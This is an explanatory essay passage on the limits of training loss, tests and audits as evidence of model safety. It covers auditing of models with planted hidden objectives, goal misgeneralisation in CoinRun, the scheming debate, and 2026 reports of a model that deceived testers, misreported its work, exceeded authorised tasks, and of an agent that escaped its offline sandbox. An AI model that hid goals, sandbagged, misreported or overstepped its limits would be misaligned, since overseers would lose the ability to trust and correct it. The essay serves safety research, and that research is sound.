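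The times are weak evidence of how useful autoencoders are. Teams 1 and 2 were originally a single team, which the organisers split after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, with no access to the audited model, ranked one of the invented documents 20th. Autoencoders had an advantage in other cases. Two features connected with the supposed errors were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the model's turn in ordinary conversations, where a text search would have had no relevant text to match.

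*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the main lesson is that success relied heavily on the training data. That fits the table, although Team 4 was also the only team whose members came from outside the company. The documents stated the flaw plainly, which real training data may never do.

Later work has made such tests easier to repeat. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model with the same kind of flaw, along with its training data. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to models with a range of hidden behaviours, trained to resist direct questioning to different degrees, so researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models. It also cites a 2025 audit by Taylor and others, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed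 on tests.

### Why a clean inspection proves little

Inspecting a network can give researchers a reason to expect particular behaviour on untried inputs, which a low loss can't. If they identify a mechanism and confirm it by altering the network, as Stander and colleagues did, they can predict how the network will handle new inputs. The auditing teams learned why the model behaved oddly, which would have let them anticipate odd behaviour they had not yet seen.

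It is much harder to establish that a network contains no other mechanism. Suppose the two-input network had one extra hidden unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 10 · max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 2)

On data where the inputs are equal, the extra unit is always zero. Comparing activations on that data would not reveal the unit, an autoencoder trained on those activations would have no feature for it, and deleting it would change no output. Even the unusual input (1, 0) gives 0.5, as it would without the unit. But for (3, 0) the network returns 11.5 instead of the average, 1.5. The unit is obvious here because the network's formula fits on one line, but nobody can read a language model's weights that completely.

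The guarantees from Wu and colleagues are the only results here that address this problem directly, because they account for everything in the network that could change an answer, including parts nobody has noticed. A guarantee of 95% still allows errors on up to 720 of the 14,400 inputs. No one has produced a comparable guarantee for a large language model, which has far too many possible inputs to list.

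Without such a guarantee, the value of a clean audit depends on how often such audits find problems that exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If an audit would find that objective 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.7%. If the audit would find it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Researchers can estimate these detection rates for flaws they planted themselves, but they don't know whether the rates are the same for an objective that arose unintentionally in training.

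## How much confidence a trained model deserves

A low training loss shows that a network fits its training data. Developers usually want to conclude that the network has learned what they intended, which requires assuming that its function matches the intended one on inputs the data did not cover. The loss can't support this assumption, because functions that disagree on those inputs can have the same loss. Support has to come from tests on inputs outside the training data, or from knowledge of which functions training tends to produce. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, the biases of the training process govern what a model does on unfamiliar inputs.

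### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a case in which the assumption fails. They used reinforcement learning, where a network (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn reward, so high reward takes the place of low loss. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reached the coin reliably.

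The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents from several training runs with different seeds did the same. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, much as (0.5, 0.5) and (1.3, −0.3) had the same loss in the two-input network.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. To separate the two formally, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were only reacting in fixed ways to what is in front of it. In tests on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability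 of being goal-directed to paths that led to the goal's old position, and about 7% to paths that imitated an agent lost outside its one memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun comes from watching the agent play.

The agent's two parts also learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall.

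Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the 100,000 training levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward in that training set, so a developer could hardly have told from the score which goal the agent had learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent went on to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on the altered levels without reward. All three remedies exposed the agent to levels with the coin away from its usual place, which required someone to think of moving it.

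A little variety in the training data is not always enough. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

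Sometimes the training data don't determine which goal was intended. One agent learned to reach a yellow line, but its training gave it no way to tell whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Tests are the usual way to support the missing assumption. Suppose a model passes n independent tests, and let p be its true failure rate on inputs of that kind. The probability of seeing no failures is

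(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this is just under 5%. A clean result therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For large n the bound is about 3/n. (The same formula gave the limit of 26% for ten training runs, but there each "test" was a whole run.)

This is a useful guarantee, and it holds for any model, however it works inside. It also has conditions:

- The tests must be independent. If 3,000 prompts are really 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the model gets all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, there are only 100 tests and the bound is about 3%.
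- The tests must be new. If a developer adjusts the model until it passes a fixed set of tests, passing them no longer gives this bound.
- The inputs in use must come from the same distribution as the tests. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the bound rises to 1%. If some inputs never occur in testing, there is no bound for them at all.

The CoinRun agent could have passed 3,000 new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The 0.1% bound would have been correct for such levels, but the agent would still have run past most coins placed elsewhere.

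Even where the bound applies, a failure rate of 0.1% can be too high. A model that answers ten million questions a day could fail on 10,000 of them. To bound the rate at one in a million, testers would need about three million tests with no failures.

### Could a model behave well only in tests?

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal at once because the agent was not hiding it. Some researchers worry that a more capable model could recognise that it is in training and behave well for that reason. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022), an Anthropic researcher, calls this deceptive alignment in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He uses an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child, and some want control for their own ends and will behave well until they have it. The helpers and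 the schemers act alike while the child is choosing.

If such a model existed, the statistical bound would not cover its behaviour outside tests. When a reader asked why developers couldn't test on different inputs, Hubinger answered that the model might change its behaviour only on an input that developers cannot produce, because recognising an input can be easier than producing it. For example, checking the prime factors of a huge number takes one multiplication, but finding them can be practically impossible.

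Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. He analyses two cases that differ in path dependence, which is how much the function a network finally learns depends on the route training took.

If training has low path dependence, every run of a recipe ends with much the same function, the one training's biases favour. Hubinger takes simplicity to be an important bias. He divides a model's complexity into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its objective, and argues that the candidate models differ mainly in their objective. There is roughly one way to have exactly the intended objective, and that objective may be complicated to specify. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term objective, including a very simple one, because any of them gives it a reason to do well in training.

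When training is highly path-dependent, the order in which the model learns things matters. Early in training, it picks up rough proxies for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to go right. Later it learns how its own training works. According to Hubinger, a small change can then turn the proxies into long-term goals, and this immediately improves the model's score because the model now uses everything it has learned about the training process to do well.

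Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, disputed both analyses. He argued that a deceptive model must also represent the training objective to fake pursuing it. An aligned model could use that representation as its goal, so the deceptive model need not be simpler. In the second case, Kirk doubted that a model would develop detailed knowledge of the training objective while its goals stayed crude. If that knowledge helps in training, the goals should improve along with it. Long-term goals may not be an easy modification either, since the model must be able to plan that far ahead.

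### Arguments from counting

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a related argument about deceptively aligned models, which it calls "schemers". The argument is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have any of a wide range of goals and do equally well. In this sense there are more high-reward schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

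Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions get the 992 training problems right, and a function picked at random from these would get only about one new problem in 19,999 right. Counting would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise. Wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more of the functions that fit the training problems and fail on new ones.

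Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, by which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a 50% chance.

They also reject the idea that a model has one part that holds a goal and separate machinery that pursues it. On their view, a goal is a way of summarising behaviour, so a list of possible goals isn't a list of things that training chooses among. The CoinRun agent gives this view some support because its actor and critic had learned different things. But the agent also went competently to the wrong place, which is what a developer would care about.

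Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of training count against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Hubinger's rough estimate is about 90% for reinforcement learning scaled up indefinitely in complex environments. The estimates concern different conditions, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

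### Answers to the overfitting reply

Hubinger says the essay makes "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake". He objects that it counts functions, when the argument should count the ways of specifying them. A simple function leaves more of the specification free, so there are more ways to specify it.

Suppose programs are strings of 20 bits. The correct rule for addition takes 10 bits and the other 10 can be anything, so 1,024 programs compute it. A table that memorises the training answers and gives arbitrary ones elsewhere takes 18 bits, so only four programs compute each table. If there are 100 such tables, memorising functions outnumber the rule by 100 to 1, but only 400 programs memorise, compared with 1,024 that compute the rule. The argument therefore no longer predicts overfitting if we count programs instead of functions.

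Whether counting programs predicts schemers depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that 1,000 scheming goals would earn full reward, compared with one intended goal. If the extra reasoning that a schemer needs takes 8 more bits, each scheming goal has 1/256 as many programs as the intended one, so scheming programs outnumber intended ones by about 4 to 1. If it takes 12 more bits, intended programs outnumber scheming ones by about 4 to 1. For a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the share of weight settings that produce each behaviour, and that share predicts the outcome only if training finds behaviours in proportion to it.

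Carlsmith defended the hazy version of the counting argument with a comparison. Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we can reasonably guess that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess the cinema, but that mistake doesn't justify confidence that he didn't eat Chinese food. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit shows that training favours some solutions over others, but we still need to know whether it favours schemers.

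Success on held-out examples is strong evidence against overfitting but almost no evidence against scheming. An overfitted network does badly on those examples, so developers notice the problem, whereas a scheming network would do well on them.

Carlsmith accepts that his argument isn't rigorous. He thinks the extra reasoning a schemer must do counts against schemers more than the simplicity of their goals counts in their favour. He also says direct evidence about the biases of training could quickly outweigh any counting argument. Belrose and Pope already claim to have such evidence, so the dispute is largely about what those biases are.

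### Which premises the experiments bear on

The experiments in earlier sections support the premise that many solutions fit the training data but behave differently on other data. The auditing experiment also shows that a model can conceal an objective, at least after special training.

The experiments contradict the premise that training is equally likely to find any function that fits the data. On very simple tasks, training finds functions similar to those that randomly guessing the weights would find. This supports counting weight settings instead of functions as a first approximation, although the optimiser can change which functions training finds.

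The evidence on path dependence is mixed. Networks pretrained on the artificial world of cities reached similar losses but differed greatly in how well they generalised, which suggests high path dependence. The Pythia models became more alike on common tokens and less alike on rare ones. The CoinRun agents learned the same wrong rule with every seed, so all the runs of a recipe can share a fault even if path dependence is low. Both of Hubinger's cases require a network that reasons about its own training, and none of these networks is known to have done so.

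No experiment has directly tested whether schemers occupy more of weight space than other high-reward models, or whether an ordinary training run would reach them more easily. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited CoinRun as a hopeful sign, because the agent learned the intended rule even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the 2% of levels that were randomised. Another commenter replied that scheming was far beyond such an agent. The result is good evidence about how networks generalise from varied examples, but the agent could not have chosen to behave well in order to pass the test.

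### Is it enough to shape the data?

Although 2,000 altered levels can largely repair an agent, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that choosing the data well is not enough to get the behaviour developers want. They point out that most current methods of making a language model behave as intended, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human ratings, work by changing the data that the model in effect learns from. The data determine the model's internal structure only indirectly, through the loss landscape and the course of training, and that structure determines what the model does in new situations. Without knowing how these steps work, a developer can't tell which structure a dataset will produce.

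Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development with industrial chemistry. Engineers control the ingredients and conditions in both, and scaling laws predict a model's test loss much as reaction kinetics predict a chemical yield. But nobody can predict the other properties of the finished model in this way. The researchers conclude that tests alone will not give adequate assurance for widely deployed general systems, because standard tests can't distinguish models that solve the same problem differently.

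Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the view that developers don't need to understand a trained network's structure, because they can find and fix faults by experiment. CoinRun fits this view fairly well, since the researchers repaired the agent without knowing how it worked. The mazes fit it less well, because a modest amount of variety was not enough there and nobody had a theory to predict how much would be. Repair by experiment also depends on discovering the fault before it does serious harm. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that earlier powerful and dangerous technologies give no reason to expect a shallow, empirical understanding to be safe.

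Others think such an understanding is out of reach. Supporters of the project reply that it can be difficult and still be necessary. That is true, but until it succeeds, developers have to rely on imperfect checks when deciding whether to release a model.

### What each further check adds

The CoinRun agent is a convenient case for comparing these checks, because its fault is known.

| Check | What it adds to a low training loss | Result for the CoinRun agent |
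|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | Detects memorisation and bounds the failure rate on such inputs | No fault, since the coin is where it always was |
| Stress tests | Covers the unusual inputs that testers think of | Fault found when testers move the coin |
| Several seeds | Shows which behaviour the recipe leaves to chance | No difference, since every seed gave the same fault |
| Checkpoints from the run | Shows when a behaviour appeared, and changes that the loss hides | Not known |
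| Inspection of internals | Can suggest inputs that nobody has tried | A warning, since the coin did not affect the critic's estimates |

Ordinary held-out tests are more informative than the first row suggests when the models compared differ widely in quality. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks and architectures that performance on familiar data predicts performance on rather different data. This finding is consistent with the seed experiments. A much better model usually does better on both kinds of data, but among runs of one recipe with nearly equal scores, such as the speech recognisers, the held-out score may not predict which will do best on different data.

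Stress tests provide the most direct evidence. A single failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but passing is evidence only about the kinds of inputs tested, and weaker evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Testers can choose inputs by asking which other rules would have earned the same reward in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so testers would move it to check whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or just the end of the level.

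Training with several seeds takes the most compute of any check, and developers rarely retrain a frontier model from scratch to do it. They can repeat the fine-tuning with less compute, but, as with the copies of BERT, comparing the resulting models can't reveal a fault they all share.

Checkpoints take little extra compute to produce, because they are saved during a run that has to happen anyway. Developers can run the same stress tests on a series of checkpoints and look for behaviour that changes while the average loss hardly moves, as in delayed generalisation. If a fault appears between two checkpoints, they can examine the data and settings from that period. The results still cover only one training run.

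Inspecting a network can raise a suspicion before anyone has found an input that confirms it. The critic's value estimates didn't depend on the coin, which would have been a good reason to test the agent with the coin moved. But someone who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and the actor ran through it. Maps of which parts of the picture most influenced the critic highlighted the end wall and sometimes the coin, so on their own they couldn't show that the coin didn't matter. An explanation drawn from a network's internals needs a behavioural test before it deserves much weight.

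Five clean results are not five independent pieces of evidence, because the checks can all miss the same problem. If nobody thinks of moving the coin, the developer runs the same uninformative test on new levels, new seeds and old checkpoints. A developer learns more from one check that could expose a particular rival rule than from many repetitions of a check that could not.

### What developers and governments do in 2026

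OpenAI acted on such checks when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users about its work.

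According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved in other respects. It was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Training a model to finish difficult tasks may reward it for continuing whether or not it has permission, much as training in CoinRun rewarded moving right. The public reports don't establish that this happened.

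OpenAI found these faults by testing behaviour and comparing the model with its predecessor. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the new model did worse in two safety evaluations. The original report in the *Wall Street Journal* did not identify them, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resembled real use. Still, the decision shows that stress tests can find problems serious enough to stop a release, even in a model that otherwise performs well, though it doesn't show how many problems such tests miss.

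Developers also monitor models while they are still in training. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI says this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Such monitoring can catch behaviour that nobody wrote a test for, but only after it has begun.

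No theory yet lets developers predict such behaviour from the training recipe, and UK AISI lists this as an open problem in its research agenda. It says that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, and asks which conditions, such as the scale of the initial weights or the order of the data, reliably lead to each. It asks whether a few measurements, such as the training loss and the local learning coefficient, could show developers which kind of solution is forming while there is still time to intervene. It also asks how much of a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on the random initialisation, and what developers would need to record during training to detect a hidden objective afterwards.
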